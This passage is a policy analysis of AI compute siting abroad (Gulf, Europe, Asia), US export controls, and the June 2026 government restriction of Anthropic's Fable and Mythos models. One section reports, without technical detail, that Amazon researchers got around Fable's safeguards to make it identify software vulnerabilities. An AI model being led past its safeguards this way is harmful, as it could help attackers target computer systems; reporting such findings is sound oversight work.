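Critics of the Gulf projects worry most about security, especially for the weights of unreleased models. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help against Iran did not mean it had "demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure."

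Other critics fear that G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing, according to Mattone (2026) in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*. The November 2026 rule has since made that harder with new chips, and G42's monitoring should help exporters learn who the customers are. Smaller Chinese customers can still rent computing power below the rule's threshold.

A separate objection is that OpenAI could become dependent on officials in Abu Dhabi. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI signed agreements there with the government, sovereign investors and energy companies, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). If those talks succeed, the same small group of officials could be OpenAI's landlord, investor and customer.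 They could then press it for favors that a landlord alone could not get, especially once the cluster is running.

The Gulf also depends on American companies. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes the region's data center plans as a huge bet on Nvidia and says turmoil at the chipmaker could complicate them. If the Emirati government seized a cluster, it would soon need replacement chips, which Washington could withhold. That leverage protects future cooperation better than it protects model weights, because a thief has to copy the weights only once.

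Some Democrats question the motives behind the approvals. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* reports that investors linked to the UAE put half a billion dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, four days before Trump's inauguration, and counts at least 10 later policy actions that benefited the UAE. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. The UAE's military help and its promised investments could also explain the approvals, so the timing alone does not show that the World Liberty investment led to them. But the timing does give Congress a reason to ask why some companies were put on the list.

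Supporters answer that the Gulf would have built AI data centers anyway. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued in May 2025 that turning these countries away would push them toward China. On this view, an American-supplied campus with American tenants is safer than one full of Huawei chips.

This argument is weaker for the UAE than for Saudi Arabia. G42 gave up Huawei equipment in 2024, a year before the framework, and Semafor describes the UAE as fully committed to American-made chips. Chinese suppliers would also have struggled to deliver hundreds of thousands of competitive chips. Without American approval, the UAE would have been more likely to build a much smaller campus than to build one of the same size with Chinese chips. Saudi Arabia had warmer ties to Chinese companies, so its alternative was somewhat more credible, though it would have faced the same shortage of chips.

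If the alternative was a smaller campus, the Gulf projects probably add some AI compute to the world's total and take some from the United States, because both chips and power are scarce. The chip shortage means that a chip sent to Abu Dhabi is unavailable to an American data center. But the Gulf can also power chips that would otherwise sit in a warehouse for lack of electricity.

BIS wrote that its UAE rule would give access to chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout." But the rule contains no cap or supply test to ensure this, unlike BIS's January 2026 rule on sales to China.

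Power may become a constraint in the UAE too. At full size, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The UAE would have to add that supply while hardening its power plants and grid against attack.

Little frontier computing has moved to the Gulf so far. The four approvals with published chip counts, two for Microsoft and one each for G42 and Humain, add up to about 160 megawatts, or an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would more than double that. The published plans also focus more on serving models to users than on training them. The two governments presented the campus as a base for reaching nearly half the world's population, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said Stargate UAE would connect every Emirati government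 agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. But a finished one-gigawatt cluster could train a frontier model as well as serve one, and the July rule would let OpenAI or xAI use it for either.

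## Do Europe and Asia offer workable alternatives?

Europe and Asia could handle some of the computing needed to serve American AI models to users, but they are unlikely to host the largest training runs before the end of 2028. About 70 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States. American companies need no export license to use chips in Norway, Japan or India, so export law does little to explain why so few of the remaining chips are there. The main obstacle in most places is the time it takes to get a large amount of power.

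### How much AI compute is outside the United States?

Nobody keeps a full count of AI chips by country. Researchers estimate the numbers from customs records, public documents or lists of known clusters, and each method misses some chips.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries. This estimate, the newest, combines customs records with figures for chips that countries make themselves.

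Customs records miss smuggled chips, and countries' records of the same trade can disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The world total was about 17.1 million, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so accounting for smuggling could move about 4 percent of the world's compute from other countries' totals to China's but would hardly change the American share.

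Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, counted data centers instead of chips. They listed 9,946 data centers using sources such as company pages, permits and grid records. For 181 of them, they found direct public evidence of AI hardware or of a building designed for it. They then trained a statistical model to recognize similar sites by features such as power capacity, cooling and server rack density, and gave doubtful cases a fractional weight.

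By this method, the world had 13.8 gigawatts of AI data centers in 2024, of which 9.2 gigawatts, or 67 percent, were in the United States. Using documented expansion plans, Xie and colleagues project 48.5 gigawatts in 2030, with the American share rising to 73 percent. The method can overlook operators that publish little about their sites. It also counts sites that mix AI and ordinary computing, without estimating how much of their electricity goes to AI.

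In an older estimate based on a database of known clusters, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the clusters' computing performance and China had 15 percent as of May 2025. But the database covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff treat the database's figures for China as a lower bound.

Epoch AI's directory of large sites is more precise about each one, because its researchers check permits and look for cooling units, backup generators and substations in satellite images. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It is less useful for estimating national shares, since the other 56 percent could be distributed differently across countries.

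AI compute is more concentrated in the United States than older kinds of computing are. Most estimates put the US share of all data center capacity at about half, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026).

Europe has only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025, according to the *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, an online scenario about Europe's future with AI. The forecasters listed every existing or announced European AI data center of at least 10 megawatts that they could find. If companies build most of what they have announced, Europe will have about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. Europe's share would reach 8 percent in 2028 and then fall back to just over 5 percent, because other regions are building too.

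### How much do American developers run abroad?

None of these estimates shows how much compute American developers use in other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many clusters over the internet. Frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so the share of their compute that is abroad could be well above or below the world average.

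The cloud companies that supply American AI developers do not publish a full breakdown of their sites by country either. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that Amazon's sites are the most widely spread of any leading company's.

OpenAI uses a data center at Øvrebø, in southern Norway, where the cloud company CoreWeave owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates its size at 42 megawatts and 51,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 percent of the 1.74 million OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025. The share of OpenAI's computing power outside the United States is probably higher, because OpenAI also rents from Microsoft, which runs data centers in many countries.

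American companies must have some of their AI compute abroad, though probably a small part of the total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and almost the same percentage was located in the United States. CoreWeave and other American companies own chips too, which brings total American ownership above 71 percent, and foreign companies own some of the chips in American data centers.

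### Why is it slow to build where no license is needed?

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), modeled the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. The model included revenue, taxes, the cost of chips, construction and power, and the time from project approval to the first running chips. That time affected the data center's value more than any cost or policy the report compared.

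A one-year delay would reduce the value of an American data center by $543 million, out of roughly $10 billion, which is more than the $441 million it would lose if the price of electricity doubled. The delay would do more damage mainly because a site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, while electricity normally costs less than a tenth of its revenue. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the initial investment and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labor makes little difference.

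The table compares typical building times. The last column applies the model's estimates for an American data center to the extra months in each country. Values between the published estimates are interpolated.

| Country | Months from approval to first running chips | Extra months compared with the United States | Value lost through the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 | None | None |
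| United Kingdom | 34 | 10 | About $480 million |
| South Korea | 40 | 16 | About $770 million |
| Germany | 42 | 18 | $877 million |

Cheap hydropower is therefore a weaker reason to build in Norway than it may seem. In this model, halving an American site's electricity costs would be worth about $220 million, the same as finishing the site roughly four months sooner.

The best foreign locations are still close to the United States in value. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A one-year delay lowers an American site's value by about 5.5 percent, so sites in Finland, Canada and India must be worth at least 94 percent as much as an American one. In the bargaining formula, if V_home is 100, V_abroad would be about 95 before the cost of moving.

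That result applies to 100 megawatts, which is no longer enough for frontier training. The model relies mostly on public data, leaves out early planning and permits, and assumes a favorable region within each country, such as Texas in the United States. Actual timelines vary widely. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 megawatts running after 13 months, while the American company Colt opened a 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

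Building abroad does not get a developer more chips, because chipmakers are already producing near full capacity, according to Europe 2031. A foreign site helps only if it can provide power sooner or at a lower total cost.

Financing can make delays worse. A project that depends on debt often has to secure the money in advance, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that the interest accumulated during a delay can cause a deal to collapse. A developer may also have to pay for better network links. Google's planned $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, for example, includes data centers, new energy supplies and undersea cables, according to ORF America's *Behind the Billions*.

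Security risks are harder to express in dollars. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists the theft of model weights, sabotage, and foreign laws that could force a company to hand over data or change how it operates. Serving a model abroad still risks theft, because the chips need a copy of the weights to answer users. But a developer can limit the possible loss by sending abroad only models it has already released.

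### What pushes developers out of the United States?

The United States has its own shortage of power. In 2024, companies seeking to connect a new power plant of more than 20 megawatts to an American grid waited a median of 30 months for approval, then another 35 months before the plant began to operate, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Buyers of large transformers in North America wait more than two years on average, and sometimes five.

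Local opposition is growing too. Brookings reports that some counties already have moratoriums on new data centers, and that bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing with support from both parties. Some governors are turning to new taxes on the electricity that data centers use.

American developers can avoid part of the wait by generating power on site, usually with gas. Xie and colleagues note that companies can install gas turbines within weeks, while new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. Brookings observes that American developers are adding on-site generation faster than their peers in most other large economies. This partly explains why the United States builds faster than Britain or Germany despite its long grid queues. A shortage of turbines or stricter limits on burning gas would therefore push developers abroad more strongly than the grid queues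 do now.

*Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models where data centers would go if companies moved them to places better able to supply them. The United States is the largest source of relocated capacity, with 45 to 47 percent of the total, depending on how fast demand grows. Most of the relocated capacity goes to Canada, the Nordic countries, the Arabian Peninsula and Latin America. If demand grows faster, the Nordic countries run short of suitable capacity, and much of what would have moved there from the rest of Europe goes to the Middle East instead.

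Based on the model, only some of the countries that can receive the chips without a license seem attractive places to build. Canada and the Nordic countries have limited room for more data centers, and Western Europe would itself be trying to move data centers out.

### Which European sites do American developers use?

Norway has the clearest examples of American frontier developers using computing capacity in Europe, but its best-known project has changed hands. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a campus near Narvik with 230 megawatts of capacity, room to add another 290 megawatts, and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI was to be one of the first customers.

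Bloomberg reports that Microsoft, which took over the capacity, will rent 30,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment at the same campus. According to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, the new rental starts in 2027. The campus survived the loss of its intended customer, which is good for Norway, but a developer that gives up a foreign site may find that another American company has taken its place when it wants to return.

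OpenAI's site at Øvrebø is much smaller but already running. Its landlord, Bulk, has cleared a large area next to it and may build more AI data centers there, though satellite images from August 2026 did not show whether CoreWeave would use them. The leased data center at Tydal, reportedly for Anthropic, will add 121 megawatts by March 2027. Including Narvik's first 230 megawatts, the three Norwegian sites total 393 megawatts, less than a third of Colossus 2's capacity.

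American companies have made smaller commitments in Britain and Portugal. In the fall of 2025, Nscale, the cloud company behind the Narvik campus, announced two further sites for Microsoft:

- Loughton, northeast of London, was to have about 23,000 GB300 chips from early 2027. The site would start with 50 megawatts and could grow to 90.
- Sines, on the Portuguese coast, was to have 12,600 GB300s from early 2026, which would draw about 25 megawatts. The campus around them has plans for more than a gigawatt.

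France has the largest plans. Europe 2031 forecasts that France will have 37 percent of Europe's AI compute by 2031, or nearly 8 gigawatts, compared with 9 percent each for Norway and Germany. French nuclear plants provide steady power, and the government has chosen sites where large data centers can get permits and a grid connection more quickly.

Much of this capacity may go to other customers. The French AI developer Mistral is planning a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, near Paris, with the state investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia, and MGX of Abu Dhabi. The partners announced in 2025 that it would begin operating in 2028. An American developer could presumably rent space there, but it would have to compete with Mistral for it.

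In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together had less computing power than the single cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. They expected that gigawatt-scale projects in France and Australia would at best match what the leading American companies had built years earlier.

The European Union also wants to support several "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but then postponed its formal call for proposals. A year later, nobody had started construction. By comparison, Stargate Abilene received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 of them by December.

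The gigafactories would do little for American developers even if they were on schedule, because their main purpose is to give European companies and researchers compute. They could also make it harder for American companies to build data centers in Europe, since both would need the same grid connections and chips.

### Would a European site change a developer's duties under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act applies to companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based and wherever they trained the model. A developer that sells in the EU has to document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If the model is among the most powerful, the developer must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

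The EU AI Act's preamble says developers should respect EU copyright rules wherever they train their models, so that nobody gains an advantage by training in a country with weaker rules.

Building a data center in Europe changes an American developer's obligations under the EU AI Act very little. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell in the EU, so they would have the same duties even if they had no chips there. A developer that trained a model in France and never offered it in Europe would mostly fall outside the rules for general-purpose models.

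A site brings other legal duties. EU law requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, and every large AI site far exceeds that. The developer or its landlord would also need local permits, and local courts would have power over the building and its equipment. These duties could delay a project, but they do not depend on which models the developer runs.

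The Act gives American developers little reason either to build in Europe or to avoid building there, because a company could escape it only by giving up European customers, as OpenAI's chief executive briefly threatened to do in 2023.

### Are Japan, South Korea and India ready?

Japan has customers and close political ties to Washington, but American developers' known AI sites there are small. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's partners in Stargate, bought part of a former Sharp display factory in Sakai, near Osaka, to convert into a 150-megawatt data center. It planned to open the site in 2026 and use it for services based on OpenAI's models. A site that size could serve Japanese companies but would be too small for the largest training runs.

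South Korea has announced much larger projects. Europe 2031 lists one of 3 gigawatts and another of 1 gigawatt. But in June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major concentration of AI chips operating in the country and noted that its grid upgrades often run late.

A smaller project is a better guide to how fast South Korea can build. In 2025, Amazon and the Korean conglomerate SK Group announced an AI data center in Ulsan, an industrial city on the southeast coast. They expected it to have about 41 megawatts of capacity by late 2027 and its full capacity of about 100 megawatts by early 2029. The completed site would have less than a tenth of the capacity Colossus 2 has now.

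India comes closest to offering American developers a large new location in Asia. Europe 2031 lists three announced projects there, one of 3 gigawatts and two of 1 gigawatt each. Google's hub in Visakhapatnam is to reach gigawatt scale, and Google planned to spend $15 billion on it from 2026 to 2030. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to take 100 megawatts of data center capacity from the Indian conglomerate Tata, which could later expand to 1 gigawatt.

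Google's project matters most for training because it could eventually house a large cluster that a frontier developer controls itself. Google also makes its own chips and can pay for a long project without outside lenders. OpenAI's agreement is easier to start but depends on Tata to build the data center.

Power lines could delay both companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote a researcher who says a typical line between Indian states takes 30 to 36 months to build, not counting land disputes, which often add years. Their model ranks India fifth of the ten countries because slow building outweighs its much lower labor and construction costs. If Indian projects took a year less, India would rise to second, ahead of the United States.

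### Who loses in Southeast Asia?

Malaysia already has more AI computing power than any single European site, but much of it serves Chinese companies. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's directory ranked DayOne Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor, fifth in the world by power, with 473 megawatts for computing equipment, about four times as much as Tydal. Its owner, DayOne, is tied to China mainly through ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok.

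South-east Asia had profited from dealing with both the United States and China. In *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, Wen (2026) describes the region's appeal as a neutral place where American chips could meet Chinese demand. The November 2026 rule makes that business much harder. Foreign-owned operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia now need licenses for controlled AI chips, and having large Chinese tenants can trigger a separate license requirement.

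*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) estimates that 32 percent of the four countries' live data center capacity has Chinese owners or tenants. The figure would be 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese, which is unlikely but gives an upper limit. In Malaysia and Thailand, Chinese links account for more than 45 percent of capacity. The exact share is not public because operators often keep their tenants' names secret.

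Chinese AI companies stand to lose the most computing power. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that they rent 23 percent of their compute abroad in 2026 and could rent 32 percent by 2027. About two-thirds of this foreign demand is in Southeast Asia. The companies cannot easily replace this compute at home, because the best Chinese chips are slower and in short supply.

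Local operators with mainly Chinese tenants need licenses for new chips because they are not American, and having those tenants makes the licenses harder to get. DayOne and another operator, Bridge, together hold 35 percent of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. American private equity firms own four of those ten and were considering selling them, but buyers may now offer less.

The damage could spread to banks, because some landlords may struggle to repay their loans if Chinese tenants leave and nobody replaces them. Since 2023, data centers in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans, which several banks provide together. Southeast Asian banks supplied 31 percent of this money, European banks 19 percent and Chinese banks 12 percent.

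Governments in the region reacted cautiously. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore denied condoning companies that use its name to evade other countries' laws, and began talks with American officials about the details. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule would affect investment. A few days earlier, Malaysia had started checking whether companies had re-exported imported chips. A Thai vice minister said her country had been prepared for the rule and would examine data centers more closely.

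None of the four governments openly refused to cooperate, probably because they depend on American chips and investment. But companies do not yet know how strictly the United States will apply the rule. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data center company Digital Realty, noted that the rule was still interim. Garcia Herrero added that much depends on talks between Washington and Beijing before their trade truce ends on January 10, 2027.

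### Will American companies take the empty space?

The rule could help American developers in Southeast Asia. Landlords who lose Chinese tenants will want new ones, and an American company can install its own chips there if the shipper files reports. Only 16 percent of the region's data center capacity belongs to companies that built it for their own use, compared with 48 percent in the United States. The other 84 percent is in buildings whose owners rent out space, so an American developer might not have to build a data center.

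The November 2026 rule may therefore have raised V_abroad in the bargaining formula for American developers. Malaysian companies have a harder time getting controlled chips in Johor than they did in October, but data center buildings there may soon be cheaper for American companies.

The gain is still uncertain. Garcia Herrero says to watch whether large American cloud companies take up the space, along with canceled leases, rental prices and Malaysia's server imports. Chinese tenants may stay for some time, running the chips they already use, because the rule mainly limits new shipments. A developer may also hesitate to put valuable model weights in a building whose owner has close ties to ByteDance.

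Empty data center space might not suit the newest chips. A rack of GB300s needs liquid cooling and much more power than an older rack, so a landlord may have to rebuild a data hall before an American tenant can use it. Newer buildings in Johor probably need less work than older ones in Singapore.

American companies could lose this advantage if Washington tightened the rule again. The Commerce Department has already added countries at short notice, and a developer that takes over a large site should expect to replace its chips several times. Renting computing capacity for a short time to serve models carries less of this risk than building a new campus, because the developer can leave when the contract ends.

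### What could be ready by 2028?

The table lists the projects in Europe and license-free Asia that have a known American user or a close link to an American developer, and compares them with OpenAI's plans in the United States. In October 2025, OpenAI said that its US Stargate sites had more than 8 gigawatts of planned capacity, with over $450 billion of investment over the following three years. Those plans may have changed since, and some of the capacity could arrive after 2028.

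| Site | Capacity by the end of 2028, in megawatts | American user or link | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Øvrebø, Norway | 42 | OpenAI | Running |
| Tydal, Norway | 121 | Reportedly Anthropic | By March 2027 |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 | Microsoft | Newest chips from 2027 |
| Loughton, Britain | Up to 90 | Microsoft | First chips planned for early 2027 |
| Sines, Portugal | About 25 | Microsoft | First chips planned for early 2026 |
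| Sakai, Japan | 150 | SoftBank, using OpenAI's models | Planned for 2026 |
| Ulsan, South Korea | About 41 | Amazon | Planned for late 2027 |
| Tata sites, India | 100 | OpenAI | No firm date |
| All eight | About 800 | Several companies | |
| Stargate sites in the United States | More than 8,000 | OpenAI | Planned within about three years of October 2025 |

The eight foreign projects add up to about a tenth of the capacity OpenAI planned to build in the United States. If Google finished a full gigawatt in Visakhapatnam by 2028 and American companies took over all of DayOne Nusajaya, the total would rise to about 2.3 gigawatts, still less than a third of OpenAI's planned American capacity.

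The list is incomplete because cloud companies also have AI chips in ordinary data centers that they do not report separately. Forecasts for whole regions are also higher. If Europe reaches 8 percent of the world's AI compute in 2028, it will have around 10 gigawatts or more, assuming world capacity more than doubles in 2026 and grows somewhat more slowly in 2027.

That forecast may be too optimistic. The plans that Xie and colleagues documented imply only about 13 gigawatts of capacity in 2030 in all countries outside the United States, including China. Their inventory probably misses some projects, while Europe 2031 assumes that companies will build most of what they announce. Actual capacity will probably fall between the two estimates, and American developers will have to share it with European companies and governments.

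Even 800 megawatts would be useful for serving AI models to customers. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its computing that year to serve its products. The eight projects could therefore have handled most of OpenAI's serving then. But several companies will share them, and OpenAI's capacity has been tripling every year. By 2028, the projects could probably serve customers in Europe and parts of Asia but not replace a developer's American sites.

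Europe and Asia would have more difficulty hosting training, because it works best with many chips in one place. Narvik's 230 megawatts would be slightly more than Stargate Abilene had at the end of 2025, so it could train models on the scale of that time. But the power capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the largest site would exceed 5 gigawatts by the end of 2028, far more than any site American developers have planned in Europe or license-free Asia.

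Developers could still move the more easily divided parts of training abroad. For example, a developer could have a model attempt tasks at sites in Norway or India and update it in Texas, but would still need a very large cluster in the United States.

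## Does computing abroad escape American control?

An American developer that moves its computing to Norway or Abu Dhabi remains largely under American control. The chips are still subject to the EAR, and US law still governs the company, its American staff and its sales to American customers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models worldwide, and running them on foreign servers would not have prevented this.

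### What happens to a chip after it leaves?

The owner of an exported chip may need a US license to sell it, move it to another country, or change who uses it or what it is used for. Few such changes require a license in Norway, but any transfer within Saudi Arabia requires one.

If Volta, the start-up supplying compute from Tydal, went bankrupt, its lenders would have to follow the same rules as Nvidia, even if they were Oslo banks that had never dealt with BIS. They could sell the chips to another Norwegian company without asking BIS, but they would need a license to ship them to a Malaysian buyer or transfer them to a Chinese-owned company in Norway.

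Foreign manufacturers can sometimes avoid the EAR because American parts make up only a small share of their product. Morrison Foerster explains that this does not work under the November 2026 control on data centers with large Chinese customers. A covered American chip remains subject to that control even inside a foreign-made server.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has limited means of enforcing these rules abroad. It warned that foreigners who help others evade the November rule could face a temporary export ban or a place on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers. But as of July 2026, it had added no one to that list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a think tank's count cited by S&P Global (2026). BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

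This offers little protection to an American frontier developer. Officials can act against it without finding its chips in Johor, because its executives, bank accounts and most of its data centers are in the United States. Its American employees also remain subject to US law when they work abroad. For example, the EAR already restrict the help Americans can give to missile programs in some foreign countries.

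### How the government shut off two AI models

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says the Trump administration created a "de facto" licensing system for AI models without a licensing law. The administration's most forceful step so far was its action against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for use in defending computer systems. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

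Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before exporting either model or letting any foreign national use it, whether abroad or in Anthropic's own offices. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

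The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company would comply, but that recalling a model over such a finding would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

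Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn them. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and the public could use Fable again the next day.

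Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but rejects more harmless requests. It also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

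It is unclear how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models, so outsiders with the Amazon report could check the claim. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

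### Did the Commerce Department have the authority?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, provides for interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

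BIS sends such a notice as an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and usually stays private. Kessler said BIS does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments to send one, although those departments review ordinary license applications. BIS normally uses the letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

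The biggest legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service, not an export. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that House members thought BIS lacked that power.

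Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who questions a model never sees its weights or source code. The department might reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to enormous numbers of questions. But the EAR do not treat showing a foreigner a program's object code, the form a computer runs, as an export to that person's country, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

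In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's legal theory at least plausible. Some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build, say, a cyberweapon. That would better support blocking those answers than banning all foreign users.

Anthropic might well have won in court, but it could not safely ignore the order while it waited for a ruling. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026, and a federal judge did not strike down the designation until late August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A frontier model kept offline for six months would have lost much of its commercial value.

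### Why the location of the servers was irrelevant

The order restricted access to two named models based on the user's nationality. A French user would have needed the same permission whether the answer came from a server in Texas or in Norway. Fable also became unavailable on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have data centers in many countries.

In practice, the user's location did not matter either. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* notes that the models were unavailable in the United States, just as they were in France, Britain and Japan.

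Foreign servers might even have strengthened the government's case. To serve each new model from Norway, a developer has to send a copy of its weights there. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. A developer with only American data centers can argue that it never exports its weights.

In the earlier example, building at home was worth 100 to a developer and the best foreign site was worth 85 after moving costs. A condition costing 30 would drive the developer abroad if it applied only to American data centers, because building at home would then be worth only 70. If the condition applies to the model wherever it runs, the foreign site is worth only 55, so the developer stays and complies even if the government does not restrict chips.

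### How voluntary is pre-release access?

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an order asking developers to cooperate voluntarily. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners.

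The order says that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing of AI models. The Commerce Department could still act under other laws, as it did against Anthropic.

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. On June 26, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider release in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that access is now voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

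Kessler's testimony in July supports that view. When a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." OpenAI could also have agreed for its own reasons, such as keeping good relations with an important customer, but the limited release was plainly not its first choice.

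The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to see it. The executive order, at least, does not distinguish between models by where a developer trains or runs them, so a company that trained its next model in Abu Dhabi could expect the same request as one that trained it in Texas.

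### What happened to the control on model weights?

The AI Diffusion Rule would have given the government a clearer legal basis for controlling models. The rule, published by BIS as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, created entry 4E091 of the EAR for the weights of the most powerful models and required a license to export those weights, with exceptions for trusted companies. The entry did not cover weights that a developer had published for anyone to download.

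The control would have covered some model weights that companies trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. A developer could not have escaped it just by training its model in Norway.

BIS removed the entry in November 2026. It was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but BIS was not enforcing it, which may be why he relied on other provisions.

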